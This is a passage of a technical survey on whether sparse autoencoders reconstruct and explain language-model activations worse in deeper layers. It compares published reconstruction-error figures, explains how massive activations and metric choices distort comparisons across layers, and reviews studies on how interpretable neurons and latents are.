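*Mixture of Lookup Experts* (2025) describes a design closer to the exact lookup table in Pythia. At inference, some of the model's MLPs are lookup tables with an entry for each token, and context affects only the weight each entry receives.

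### Where the comparison stops

A lookup table can exactly replace the first MLP only in models with parallel sublayers. In Llama 2 and Mistral, which run attention first, Graef could replace only the inputs to attention with a table, because the MLP's input already includes information that attention has moved from other tokens. GPT-2 also runs attention first, and it adds position information to the token embedding. Even in Pythia, the residual stream after layer 0 contains the output of attention as well as that of the MLP, so the training data for an SAE on that stream is not just a list of 50,000 vectors.

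The last post of *Fact Finding*, by a Google DeepMind team, tested how much context early layers use by comparing the residual stream for ordinary text with the residual stream when only the last few tokens were kept. If early layers processed only nearby tokens, the two would be identical there. With five tokens kept, they were much more similar in the early layers than in later ones, but they differed even just after layer 0. The similarity fell gradually until about layer 10 and then roughly leveled off. The team called this a "soft specialisation".

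The current token alone does not explain why the early vectors look similar. When the team kept only that token, the similarity was much lower, even just after layer 0. The first layer therefore also brings in information from the neighbouring tokens, and a little from further back. Some of its heads can attend to distant tokens. GPT-2 small, for example, has a head at layer 0 that attends to earlier copies of the current token.

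The averages also combine kinds of token that behave differently. With ten tokens left, the vectors after layer 0 hardly changed for most word pieces and less common words, but they changed noticeably for common words such as "and", and more still for punctuation. The team guesses that the model has to detokenize a piece of a word before it can do much else with it, whereas a comma is already complete and can start to collect information about the whole clause. A layer 0 dictionary that does well on word pieces such as "tarian" may therefore do worse on commas.

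## Does reconstruction error grow with depth?

If the first layers are easy to decompose because they work like lookup tables, SAEs should reconstruct their activations more accurately than those of deeper layers. They do, but the difference is smaller and less regular than one might expect. In five language models with comparable figures, SAEs left more of the variance unexplained in a late layer than in an early one, with increases ranging from 8% to 110%. In four of the models, nearly all of the increase came before the middle of the network. In the fifth, SAEs reconstructed the middle layer most accurately.

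### Five models at three depths

Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, trained SAEs at three sites in every layer of Gemma 2 2B (26 layers) and Gemma 2 9B (42 layers): the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream after the layer. They plotted error against L0 for layers spaced evenly through both models and described performance as consistent and smoothly varying. So they saw no depth at which the method suddenly stopped working, though error could still rise gradually with depth.

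Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured reconstruction error in SAEs that other teams had released, using Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens. The SAEs came from Gemma Scope; *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), which covers the newer Gemma 3 models; and *Llama Scope* (2024) and *Qwen-Scope* (2026), which cover models from Meta and Alibaba.

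The table gives the FVU of residual-stream SAEs with nearly equal L0 at three depths. The figures in parentheses exclude the direction along which the activations vary most, because a few very large values along it can distort the FVU.

| Model | Latents | L0 | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B (26 layers) | 16,384 | 72–82 | Layer 6: 0.19 (0.20) | Layer 12: 0.21 (0.26) | Layer 22: 0.25 (0.26) |
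| Gemma 2 9B (42 layers) | 131,072 | 49–58 | Layer 9: 0.17 (0.18) | Layer 21: 0.18 (0.27) | Layer 35: 0.22 (0.23) |
| Gemma 3 1B (26 layers) | 16,384 | 58–62 | Layer 7: 0.06 (0.13) | Layer 13: 0.12 (0.27) | Layer 22: 0.20 (0.27) |
| Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) | 32,768 | 29–32 | Layer 6: 0.40 (0.41) | Layer 16: 0.37 (0.38) | Layer 27: 0.42 (0.44) |
| Qwen3 8B (36 layers) | 65,536 | 50 | Layer 7: 0.24 (0.25) | Layer 18: 0.33 (0.34) | Layer 30: 0.28 (0.31) |

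Only comparisons along a row mean much, since dictionary size and L0 differ between models. The Qwen row also excludes the 0.8% of activation vectors with the largest norms (lengths).

By the figures in parentheses, error is higher in the late layer than in the early one in every model. Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B have their highest error in the middle layer, where Elhage and colleagues expected the residual stream to be hardest to interpret. In Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 3 1B, error rises from the early layer to the middle one and then stays level. Llama 3.1 8B has its lowest error in the middle layer, and the same is true of its wider SAEs, which have 131,072 latents.

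These differences are small enough that the choice of test text matters. Neuronpedia's figures imply an FVU of about 0.25 for what appears to be the same layer 12 SAE that scores 0.21 here. That gap is as large as the one between layers 12 and 22 in the table.

The table also starts too deep in the network to test the lookup argument properly. Its shallowest layers are about a fifth of the way through, and by that point detokenization may be over, along with much of the lookup-like work.

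### The first few layers

In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on all 28 layers of Qwen3-1.7B, including those missing from the table. The SAEs had 16,000 or 65,000 latents and an L0 of 80 or 160. In layers 0 and 1, the SAEs for the residual stream and the MLP outputs preserved most of the model's performance. These SAEs did much worse in layers 2–4, then gradually better from layer 5 to layer 27.

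Performance was hardest to preserve in the early layers just after layers 0 and 1, where it was easiest. He and colleagues suggest that layers 2–4 are a transitional stage in which features mix more strongly. This would fit Busigin and Pinter's finding that Llama 2 7B assembles split words at a similar depth. The number of later layers an error passes through can't explain the dip, because errors at layers 0 and 1 pass through even more.

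The share of variance explained showed no such dip in the residual stream, and He et al. describe it as substantial throughout the network. In the larger Qwen3-4B, however, SAEs explained notably less of the variance in the MLP outputs of the middle layers. He et al. suggest that those MLPs encode more complex and entangled features. This explanation is close to the worry about deeper layers, but they didn't test it.

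The clearest evidence that reconstruction is easy at the start of a model comes from a transformer that doesn't process language. In *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations*, Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026) studied a 14.5-million-parameter model that predicts the next event in a patient's medical record. Each token stands for an event such as a diagnosis, a drug or a laboratory result within some range. They trained SAEs with 3,072 latents and an L0 of 16 at ten points, which they call layers 0 to 9. The model has only eight transformer layers, because layer 0 is the input and layer 9 comes after the final normalization.

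| Records | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 6 | Layer 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outpatient (INSPECT) | 1.000 | 0.972 | 0.927 | 0.891 | 0.848 | 0.860 |
| Intensive care (MIMIC-IV) | 1.000 | 0.984 | 0.952 | 0.919 | 0.895 | 0.884 |

The figures are explained variance, so higher is better. In the outpatient records, explained variance falls to its lowest point at layer 6 and then recovers slightly. In the intensive care data, it keeps falling through the final layer, although Sainsbury and colleagues describe a U-shaped curve with its lowest point at layer 6 in both datasets.

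The lookup argument predicts the perfect score at the input. The model's vocabulary has only 220 or 239 tokens, depending on the dataset, so the SAE has at least twelve latents for each token. Nearly half of the latents at layer 0 of the outpatient model each fired on only one token type, compared with 0.5% at layer 6. The advantage fades quickly, with about 70% of the total fall in explained variance occurring by layer 3 in both datasets. A language model's vocabulary is hundreds of times larger, so its SAEs may not have this advantage even at the input.

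### Why layers are hard to compare

Raw squared error is not comparable across layers. Lieberum and colleagues note that activation norms can vary by several orders of magnitude between layers and sites, so an error that is tiny in one layer could be larger than the whole activation in another. FVU corrects for this by measuring error relative to the layer's own variance, but it has other problems.

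One is that papers don't all divide by the same thing. *Llama Scope* defines explained variance as

$$1 - \frac{\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\lVert x \rVert^2}$$

so it compares the error with the full squared length of the activation rather than with its distance from the mean. Suppose a layer's variance is 1 and its mean activation has a squared length of 4. The average squared length is then 5, and an SAE with an FVU of 0.30 gets a score of about $1 - 0.30/5 = 0.94$ instead of 0.70. If the mean grows with depth relative to the variance, the SAEs will seem to improve with depth even when they don't. (The Llama figures in the table above use the ordinary FVU.)

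A bigger distortion comes from what researchers call massive activations. These are unusually large values in a few dimensions, often at the first token of a text. MLPs in the early layers write them into the residual stream, and attention heads use them as a place to direct attention when they have nothing useful to copy. A single direction can then account for nearly all of the variance. If $w$ is that direction's share, the FVU splits into two parts:

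$$\text{FVU} = w \, \text{FVU}_{\text{top}} + (1 - w)\, \text{FVU}_{\text{rest}}$$

In the SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained themselves, the error along the top direction was almost zero, so the FVU was close to $(1-w)$ times the error in the other directions. At layer 14 of the 28 in Qwen2.5 7B, the top direction held about 99.9% of the variance ($w \approx 0.999$). Their SAE at that layer explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the top direction.

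This matters for comparing layers because $w$ differs between them. In Pythia-1.4B, which has 24 layers, the top direction held 94% of the variance at layer 3, 93% at layer 12 and only 11% at layer 23. If SAEs at these three layers reconstructed the top direction perfectly and missed exactly 20% of the remaining variance, their FVUs would be about 0.012, 0.014 and 0.18. The error would seem to grow sharply with depth, even though the SAEs were equally good at reconstructing everything outside the top direction.

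The distortion can also make deep layers look easier to reconstruct than early ones. When Delisle and Tan tested the Qwen3 8B SAEs on all activations, the FVU fell with depth, from 1.02 at layer 7 to 0.23 at layer 18 and 0.07 at layer 30. An FVU above 1 is worse than always predicting the mean. The Qwen team had filtered out activations with extreme norms during training, so the SAEs had never learned to reconstruct them. Excluding these activations, which make up less than 1% of the total, gives the figures in the table, which are 0.24, 0.33 and 0.28 for the same layers.

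The figures that exclude the direction of greatest variance are therefore the better guide, but they may also leave out ordinary information, especially in layers where no massive activations dominate that direction.

Using a fixed L0 can also make error grow with depth. If a deeper layer represents more things at once, the same number of active latents has to cover more, and the SAE will do worse even if each of those things is a clean, separate feature. Higher error in a deep layer may then only mean that the SAE needs more latents per token. Sainsbury and colleagues found that at layer 6 of the outpatient model, doubling L0 to 32 raised explained variance from 0.848 to 0.939, which is higher than at layer 2 with an L0 of 16. Doubling the dictionary size instead raised it only to 0.851.

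The same is true of language models. At layer 22 of Gemma 2 2B, an SAE with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 121 had an FVU of 0.17. The smaller SAE in the table had an FVU of 0.25 at that layer and 0.19 at layer 6. So a researcher can more than make up for the difference in depth by using a larger dictionary and more active latents, but will then have more latents to interpret on every token.

Some evidence suggests that deeper layers need more active latents. McDougall and colleagues also trained models that share one budget of active latents among several layers. They report, without giving figures, that the number of active latents rose through the network and dropped near the end. If that holds generally, comparing layers at equal L0 makes later layers look harder to reconstruct than they would with a budget suited to each layer.

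Delta loss avoids some of these problems, but it also depends on the layers after the SAE. An error at layer 3 passes through many more layers than an error at layer 20, and those layers could amplify it or compensate for it. Lad and colleagues found that models kept most of their accuracy when a middle layer was missing, so some compensation seems possible.

In Pythia-1.4B, inserting one of Delisle and Tan's SAEs did the most damage at the last layer. The model's loss was 3.25 with the SAE at layer 3, 3.23 at layer 12 and 3.67 at layer 23. The loss without an SAE is the same for all three, so the delta loss is 0.44 higher at layer 23 than at layer 12. This means that the model gave the correct token about 36% less probability, on a geometric average, with the SAE at layer 23 than with the one at layer 12. No later layer can compensate for an error at layer 23, so it directly affects the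 next-token scores. The SAE's error may also have been larger there. This is the reverse of the pattern in Qwen3-1.7B, where the deeper layers did better than layers 2–4.

### When FVU and delta loss disagree

An invented example shows how the two measures can rank layers in opposite orders. Suppose the activations in each of two layers have two independent parts. One part records the document's formatting and has a variance of 90, but hardly affects the next token. The other records whether the sentence is negated and strongly affects the next token, though its variance is 10. Each unit of squared error adds 0.001 to the loss if it falls on the formatting part and 0.05 if it falls on the negation part.

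| | Error in formatting | Error in negation | FVU | Delta loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer A | 18 | 0 | 18/100 = 0.18 | 18 × 0.001 = 0.018 |
| Layer B | 0 | 8 | 8/100 = 0.08 | 8 × 0.05 = 0.40 |

Layer B's SAE is more than twice as good by FVU but about 22 times worse by delta loss, because it has lost most of the information about negation.

Something similar happened in Qwen2.5 7B when Delisle and Tan changed how they trained the SAE for layer 14. They rescaled the activations to make the variance more equal across directions, trained the SAE on them, and then reversed the rescaling. The FVU, the usual measure of reconstruction error, more than doubled, from 0.0004 to 0.0010, even though the error outside the top direction fell from 0.32 to 0.20 and the model's loss with the SAE in place fell from 2.50 to 2.46.

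The measures also differ in how they compare sites within a layer. Lieberum and colleagues found roughly the same FVU for attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream, but consistently higher delta loss for the residual stream. They think this is because one sublayer's output is usually a small part of the stream, so even a large error in it does little harm. An error in the residual stream itself affects all the input to later layers, even if it is small in relative terms.

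He and colleagues seem to contradict this, since their residual-stream SAEs preserved performance better than their attention SAEs. Both results could be right if He and colleagues computed recovery relative to ablation, which makes residual-stream SAEs look better. To test whether error grows with depth, it is safest to compare layers only at the same site and with the same measure.

### What the SAE leaves out

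Two layers with the same FVU may differ in what their SAEs miss. FVU measures only the size of the error, but the kind of error also matters. Wes Gurnee found that SAE errors damage a model's predictions more than random errors of the same size. One plausible reason is that a random error spreads over thousands of directions, most of which have little effect on the output, whereas an SAE's error may fall on directions the model uses.

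Engels, Smith and Tegmark's *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also points to structure in the error. As Delisle and Tan summarize it, much of the error is linearly predictable from the SAE's input activation, $x$. This has at least two possible explanations. An SAE that always returned 90% of the activation would leave an error of exactly $0.1x$, which is perfectly predictable even if no feature is missing. An SAE with no latent for some direction would also leave a predictable error, the activation's component along that direction, which could be a feature the dictionary lacks. Neither this result nor Gurnee's shows by itself that more is missing in deeper layers, but both are reasons not to treat the missing variance as noise.

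Delisle and Tan also cite SAEBench, a 2025 set of tests by Karvonen and colleagues, for the finding that a better trade-off between sparsity and error doesn't reliably make latents better at detecting concepts or easier to explain. So even if reconstruction error were the same in every layer, the latents in deep layers could still be harder to understand.

SAEs with similar errors may not contain the same latents. To test this, researchers train two SAEs on the same activations from different random starting points. They count a latent as shared if the other SAE has a decoder column pointing in a similar direction (cosine similarity of at least 0.7). In the clinical model, the share of latents that matched fell with depth, from 42% at the input to 24% at layer 3 and 20% at layer 9. In Pythia-1.4B it rose, from 30% at layer 3 to 63% at layer 12 and 65% at layer 23.

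The matching methods differed slightly, which is unlikely to reverse the trend, but the difference in vocabulary size might. In the clinical model, every token can have its own latent, so separate SAEs can easily learn the same latents. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, but Delisle and Tan's SAEs had only 8,192 latents. If layer 3 still largely represents individual tokens, each SAE would have room for only some of them, and two SAEs could represent different subsets. Nobody has tested this explanation. If it is right, the lookup-like nature of early layers makes them harder to decompose reliably when the dictionary is too small.

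### Error also grows with context

Lieberum and colleagues measured how reconstruction error varies with position in a text rather than depth. They used SAEs with 131,072 latents on a middle layer of Gemma 2 9B. The error was close to zero at the start of a text and rose rapidly over the first few tokens. It was almost flat after about 100 tokens for attention outputs and leveled off more gradually for the residual stream. For MLP outputs, it peaked at around the tenth token and then declined slightly, perhaps because much of the computation in MLPs involves short phrases. Other layers and models gave similar curves.

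This comparison keeps the layer and the SAE the same while changing the amount of context. At the first token after the marker that opens a text, attention can copy only from the marker and the token itself. The activation therefore depends only on that token, however deep the layer is, so at that position even a middle layer is an exact lookup table with one entry per vocabulary token. The near-zero error there suggests that context, rather than depth alone, makes deep layers hard to reconstruct.

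Lieberum and colleagues plotted the raw reconstruction error by position rather than the FVU, which weakens the evidence. If activations vary less at the start of a text, that would also make the error smaller there. Delta loss was also slightly lower over the first few tokens, particularly for the residual stream, but the measurements were noisy.

Error also doesn't keep rising as a text gets longer. Delisle and Tan tested a released SAE for layer 6 of 12 in Pythia-160M. Outside the top direction, its FVU was 0.19 on 128-token passages and 0.18 on 2,049-token passages. The added difficulty seems to come from the first stretch of context, where a token changes from an isolated word to part of a sentence.

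## Do neurons and learned features become harder to explain with depth?

Researchers have tested whether neurons, and later SAE latents, get harder to explain with depth, and their results conflict. Reconstruction error doesn't measure this. Neurons seem to be most polysemantic in the early layers, contrary to the concern that deeper neurons are harder to explain. SAE latents are easiest to describe in the first layer if the description covers what activates them, and near the last layer if it covers how they affect the model's output.

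### Neurons are most tangled near the start

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues searched the MLP neurons of seven Pythia models for over 100 features, such as the language of a text or a person's occupation. They used sparse probes, each limited to a few neurons. A probe limited to one neuron finds the neuron that best matches a feature. If a probe does much better with several neurons, the model may be spreading the feature over them.

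For the early layers, the researchers chose 21 compound words, such as "social security", whose meaning differs from that of their two parts. Many neurons fired on one of these compounds and almost never on other word pairs that contained only one of its parts. But on a larger sample of text, the same neurons also fired on a huge variety of unrelated phrases. For example, one neuron at layer 1 of the 6-layer Pythia-70M fires on "prime factors" but also on "International Coven", presumably the start of "International Covenant".

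The model can still recognize "social security" by combining such neurons. Gurnee and colleagues found three neurons in the same layer that respond to the phrase. Each also responds to other things, some more strongly than to "social security", but the sum of the three activations separated the phrase almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens they observed.

This is an efficient way to store phrases. If each neuron fires on a random 1% of all phrases, only about one phrase in a million activates all three neurons in a given group. A layer of Pythia-70M has 2,048 neurons, which form about 1.4 billion possible groups of three, so it could represent far more phrases than it has neurons. Two-token phrases also don't interfere with one another, because only one can end at any position in the text.

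Gurnee and colleagues looked for evidence of this scheme in the weights. A neuron that detects a pair of words must not activate on either word alone. If "social" and "security" each add 1 to the neuron's input, an offset of −1.5 leaves +0.5 for the pair and −0.5 for either word alone, and a negative input produces almost no activation. They argued that representing many phrases with few neurons requires large input weights and strongly negative offsets. This combination was much more pronounced in roughly the first 25% of layers than in the rest.

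The weights are weaker evidence than the compound words, because a neuron that detects just one rare thing also needs a high threshold. Voita and colleagues found thousands of such neurons in the first half of OPT, most of which fire only on variants of a single word, so early layers probably contain both kinds.

Gurnee and colleagues found neurons in the middle layers that seem to respond to one kind of context, such as French text or US patent documents. One neuron in layer 6 of the 16-layer Pythia-1B fires on "return", a keyword in many programming languages, only in Go code. Ablating a context neuron made the model's predictions worse in the matching context and hardly changed them elsewhere. Ablating a single neuron raised the loss on French text by an average of 8% in Pythia-70M, but by only 0.2% in the 6.9-billion-parameter model, which has over 40 times as many neurons.

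They suggest that a model dedicates a whole neuron to context because context matters for nearly every token in a passage. Context can also occur alongside many other features, which makes it harder to store in superposition than phrases that never occur at the same position.

They also caution that monosemanticity is extremely hard to prove. Their French neuron also fires on French names in English text. Another neuron picked out the titles of scientific papers almost perfectly in their test data, with an F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses) above 0.95, but titles made up less than half of its activations. The rest were section headings, which were too rare in the test data to affect the score. The method finds the neuron that best matches each feature on a list, so it can show that dedicated neurons exist in the middle layers, but not how common they are.

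In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) tested how well GPT-4 could explain a neuron after reading passages that activate it. OpenAI released explanations for all 307,200 neurons of the 48-layer GPT-2 XL, but most were poor. Neurons at layer 10 had an average score of 0.147, according to *Automated Interpretability*, a page of course notes from Bau Lab. The score measures the correlation between predicted and real activations, so 0.147 accounts for only about 2% of the variance.

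Part of the problem was using neurons as the unit of analysis. When Bills and colleagues searched the same layer for directions that GPT-4 could explain well, the directions they found had an average score of 0.718, higher than about 98.5% of the neurons. This shows that a layer can contain directions that are easy to explain even if its neurons are not. But a search for high scores can be expected to find some, and a few well-explained directions may account for little of what the layer does.

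A high score doesn't show that a neuron is monosemantic, either. In ten billion tokens of text, 16 of the 20 strongest activations of the "prime factors" neuron were on German words beginning with "Schönhe". A language model given those passages would probably explain the neuron as a detector of such words. The usual test uses equal numbers of strongly activating passages and random ones. The explanation would be right about most of the strongly activating passages and would correctly predict little activity on most of the random ones, so it could score well without mentioning "prime factors" or anything else the neuron responds to. Early neurons could therefore score higher than deeper ones on this test and still be more polysemantic.

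*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) applies two stricter tests to the GPT-2 XL explanations. The first checks whether a neuron fires on all the text that fits its explanation and on nothing else. The second intervenes on the neuron to check whether the model uses it to handle the concept in the explanation. Even the highest-confidence explanations had high error rates, and their neurons had little or no causal effect on how the model handled the concept.

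### SAE latents in a six-layer model

SAEs should help most where neurons mix the most features, and the first comparison across layers fits this. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained SAEs on the residual stream of Pythia-70M, a six-layer model. This work had reassured Bricken and colleagues about deeper models.

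They scored 150 SAE latents per layer with the method of Bills and colleagues, and did the same for directions from four other sources. Random directions and the stream's coordinates served as simple baselines. The other two sources were principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which activations vary most, and independent component analysis (ICA), which finds directions along which the activations look least like a bell curve.

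The SAE latents had a large lead in the early layers, but the lead shrank with depth. ICA did about as well as the SAE at layer 4, and at layer 5, the last layer, the SAE was hardly better than the alternatives.

The scores varied widely even in the early layers. Cunningham and colleagues list the first five latents at layer 1, in the dictionary's arbitrary order. GPT-4's explanation "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, while "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11, meaning that its predictions were slightly worse than chance. The five scores average 0.31.

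Scores were much lower when the test used only random passages, as Bills and colleagues had found for neurons. The SAE latents still beat the other directions, especially in the early layers, so their lead there didn't come only from the easier test.

Cunningham and colleagues offer two kinds of explanation for the shrinking lead. The first is that SAEs may work less well in later layers. Their attempts to train SAEs on MLP activations give this some support. Outside the early layers, many latents never fired. In some dictionaries with twice as many latents as the layer has neurons, fewer than half of the latents were active enough to score. But these SAEs were among the first trained on a language model, so the problem may have been the training method rather than the layers.

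The second is that automated explanations may work better for early latents. Later latents build on earlier ones and may be more complex. They are often best described by their effect on the output, but GPT-4 was given only the text that activated each latent. For example, one latent at layer 5 fires inside parentheses. The text that activates it can be a date, an acronym or some other phrase, but its effect is easy to describe because the tokens it promotes most are all versions of a closing parenthesis.

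Bills and colleagues had shown that language models also sometimes struggle to find patterns in the previous or next token rather than the current one. This would lower the scores of latents that depend on context, and so favor layers with many single-token latents.

The experiment can't separate these explanations. It also measured the SAE's lead over other methods, which can shrink because the other methods improve or because the SAE gets worse. And the model has only six layers, so layer 4 is already the second-to-last. These results may therefore reflect closeness to the output more than the behavior of middle layers in a large model.

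### Tests on which deeper layers do better

Two later tests did without written explanations, and neither found the first layers best.

Gulko, Peng and Kumar (2025), in *CE-Bench*, used 5,000 pairs of short stories about 1,000 subjects. The two stories in a pair describe opposite versions of the same subject, such as an immensely powerful computer and a useless one. The researchers averaged each latent's activation over each story, which gives two lists of numbers, $V_1$ and $V_2$. They then computed

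$$\max\lvert V_1 - V_2\rvert \;+\; \max\lvert (V_1 + V_2) - I_{\text{avg}}\rvert \;-\; 0.25\,S$$

where $I_{\text{avg}}$ is the average of $V_1 + V_2$ over all pairs and $S$ is a penalty for the SAE's sparsity level. The first term is high if some latent distinguishes the two stories. The second is high if some latent responds unusually strongly or weakly to the subject.

Gulko and colleagues applied the test to Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 latents at layers 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 of the 26-layer Gemma 2 2B. Layers 10 and 15 scored highest, and the researchers concluded that middle layers could offer the most interpretable insights.

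This is reasonable evidence that the clearest latents for the overall meaning of a story are in the middle layers, which agrees with what Gurnee and colleagues found for context neurons. We can infer little from it about the typical latent. Because each of the first two terms takes a maximum, the score for a pair of stories depends on at most two of the 16,000 latents, so one excellent latent among thousands of meaningless ones could be enough for a high score. The stories also favor latents that respond to broad meaning. A latent at layer 0 that fires on the word "the" may be easy to explain, but it would hardly distinguish a story about a powerful computer from one about a useless computer.

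Comparing layers by this score has further problems. Gulko and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.71 between it and existing automated interpretability scores, but the SAEs they describe from that comparison all come from layer 12. The correlation therefore doesn't show that the score ranks layers correctly. They also write that they rescale the activation differences to make latents comparable, yet in their worked example the first term is about 109. This suggests that the score still depends on the raw size of the activations, which can differ greatly between layers.

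The other test measures whether latents separate the different meanings of a word. In *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) used 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word. The word has the same meaning in both sentences in half of the pairs, and different meanings in the other half, such as "space" for outer space and for a gap between teeth. For each sentence, they found the latent that was most active on the shared word. Specificity is the fraction of different-meaning pairs in which this latent differs between the two sentences.

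In the 12-layer GPT-2 small, specificity rose from about the sixth layer onward, even though the SAEs got worse by the usual measures, with higher reconstruction error and L0. If the trend is real, the SAEs separated meanings better in those layers. The trend also suggests that some early latents are easy to explain because they represent less. A latent that fires on "space" in every sense is easy to name, but it doesn't show which sense the model is representing.

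However, specificity alone is easy to inflate. If the top latent in an SAE of the size used here (24,576 latents) were chosen at random, it would differ between two sentences more than 99.99% of the time, so specificity would be almost perfect. But it would differ just as often when the word means the same thing in both sentences, so overall accuracy would be 50%. Minegishi and colleagues confirmed that a randomly activating SAE reaches the upper limit of specificity, and they recommend relying on accuracy or F1 instead.

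They still use specificity to compare layers. At the fourth layer, where they compared specificity with F1, SAEs trained on attention outputs had the highest specificity but the lowest F1. If the top latent becomes more erratic with depth, perhaps because more latents are active at once, specificity would rise even if the SAEs separated meanings no better.

Neither test checks whether a latent fires on all the text that fits its description. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write new passages resembling those that activate a latent, and counted how often the latent fired on them. In an SAE with about a million latents, 1,347 of those they tested had automated interpretability scores of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 fired on at most half of the new passages, and 23 on at most a fifth. Human judges, who did not know where each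 passage came from, rated 79% of the passages that failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from real examples. So in most of the failures, the passage was probably a good match and the latent should have fired.

Tian and colleagues took all their Gemma Scope SAEs from layer 12, so their study cannot show whether latents get harder to explain with depth. But their method of selecting latents could bias a comparison between layers. Of 10,000 latents in the million-latent SAE, they kept 2,061, dropping those that rarely fired and those that often stopped firing when the text was cut to ten tokens on either side. They acknowledge that this may favor simpler latents. If latents in deeper layers depend more on distant text, the same filter would remove more of them, and the remaining latents would make deeper layers look easier to explain than they are.

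### What triggers a latent and what it does

The most direct test of Cunningham and colleagues' second explanation is to describe the same latents by both their inputs and their outputs. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this for 250 latents from Gemma Scope SAEs, 50 from each of five layers of Gemma 2 2B. For each latent, an AI agent wrote an input description of the text that activates it and an output description of the tokens it promotes.

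To score an input description, a language model writes passages that should activate the latent and similar passages that should not. The input score is the harmonic mean of the two success rates, so a description scores high only if both rates are high.

To score an output description, the experimenter amplifies the latent in a passage where it already fires, and records which next-token scores rise and which fall. A language model then judges which of these tokens fit the description:

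$$S_{\text{out}} = \frac{\text{total rise of fitting tokens} - \text{total fall of fitting tokens}}{\text{total rise of all tokens}}$$

Suppose amplifying a latent raises the scores of "cute" by 2, "lovely" by 1 and "the" by 1, and lowers the score of "fierce" by 1. The description "affectionate words" fits "cute" and "lovely", so it scores (2 + 1)/4 = 0.75. The vaguer description "words for describing animals" also fits "fierce", so it scores (2 + 1 − 1)/4 = 0.50.

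After the first attempt, the agent could read the scores, run further experiments and revise its descriptions for up to ten rounds. The table shows the scores before and after this refinement.

| Layer (of 26) | Input score, before | Input score, after | Output score, before | Output score, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.230 | 0.682 |
| 6 | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.313 | 0.714 |
| 12 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.276 | 0.664 |
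| 18 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.338 | 0.719 |
| 24 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.468 | 0.697 |

The first attempts at input descriptions were clearly best at layer 0, and most of the decline came by layer 6. In deeper layers, their main fault was being too broad. At layer 24, latents stayed inactive on only 74% of the passages that shouldn't have activated them, compared with 94% at layer 0. The first attempts at output descriptions showed the opposite trend and were twice as good at layer 24 as at layer 0.

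After refinement, both trends nearly disappeared. The output scores at layers 0 and 24 were almost the same, and the input scores differed by only 0.02. This suggests that deeper latents score lower largely because their initial descriptions are poor. If the latents were meaningless, there should have been no better descriptions to find.

The improvement is probably somewhat exaggerated. The agent was trying to raise the scores the table reports, and it kept its best attempt, so some of the gain may not carry over to new test passages. A second language model agreed with the first on 87% of decisions about whether an output description was good enough, but both models judged the same evidence.

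Refinement also takes many tokens. The agent used about 760,000 per latent in a comparison on 100 of these latents. At that rate, explaining all 16,384 latents in one of these SAEs would take over 12 billion tokens, and explaining the 34 million in the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary would take about 26 trillion. A deep latent may therefore have a good explanation that the methods in general use, which take less compute, don't find.

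Those methods can miss latents that respond to words only in context. For one latent in layer 18, a list of individual words would have explained nothing. Liu and colleagues tried 255,994 tokens one at a time, each directly after the marker that opens a text, and none activated it. Adding the single word "Despite" before each token was enough to reveal the pattern, as 39 tokens then activated the latent, including "soundness" and "flawless".

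The low output scores at layer 0 are to be expected, because the effect of a latent there passes through 25 more layers before it reaches the output. One latent at layer 0 responds to "progress" and related words, but amplifying it promotes British forms such as "whilst" and "enquiry". Liu and colleagues could not find a connection between the two. In deeper layers, the connection between what a latent responds to and what it promotes is often clearer. A latent at layer 12 responds to tourism and promotes destinations such as Malibu and Puglia. Another at layer 24 responds to construction materials and promotes "mortar" and "limestone".

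Among the 215 latents for which both descriptions were good, 71% promoted something different in meaning from what activated them. An accurate description of what activates a latent therefore often leaves out what it promotes.

The trends in Gemma don't hold in every model. Liu and colleagues also tested 20 latents at each of five layers of the 28-layer Qwen3-1.7B. When the agent worked without the lessons it had learned on Gemma, the input scores were 0.82 at layer 0, 0.66 at layer 7, 0.69 at layer 14, 0.70 at layer 21 and 0.85 at layer 27. The latents were easiest to describe by their triggers at the first and last layers. The samples are small, but the difference between those two layers and the other three is fairly large.

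A similar pattern appears when researchers look only at the weights and use no text. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, compared each latent with every token in the vocabulary in two ways. The first uses the latent's encoder weights and the token embeddings, and shows which input tokens tend to activate the latent. The second uses the latent's decoder direction and the matrix that turns the final vector into next-token scores, and shows which tokens the latent promotes. Liu and Deng called a latent semantic if its top tokens were similar in spelling and in the model's representation, and if its influence was concentrated on a few tokens.

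In Gemma 2, the share of semantic latents was high in the first layers, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end. Gemma 2 uses the same matrix to embed input tokens and to predict output tokens, so comparing latents with either kind of token gave much the same result. Llama 3.1 8B uses separate matrices, and the two comparisons gave different results. Many early latents matched input tokens, but hardly any did after the first third of the model. The share matching output tokens rose from close to zero at the start to over half at the last layer. Around layer 11 of 32, fewer than 1% of latents matched either input or output tokens.

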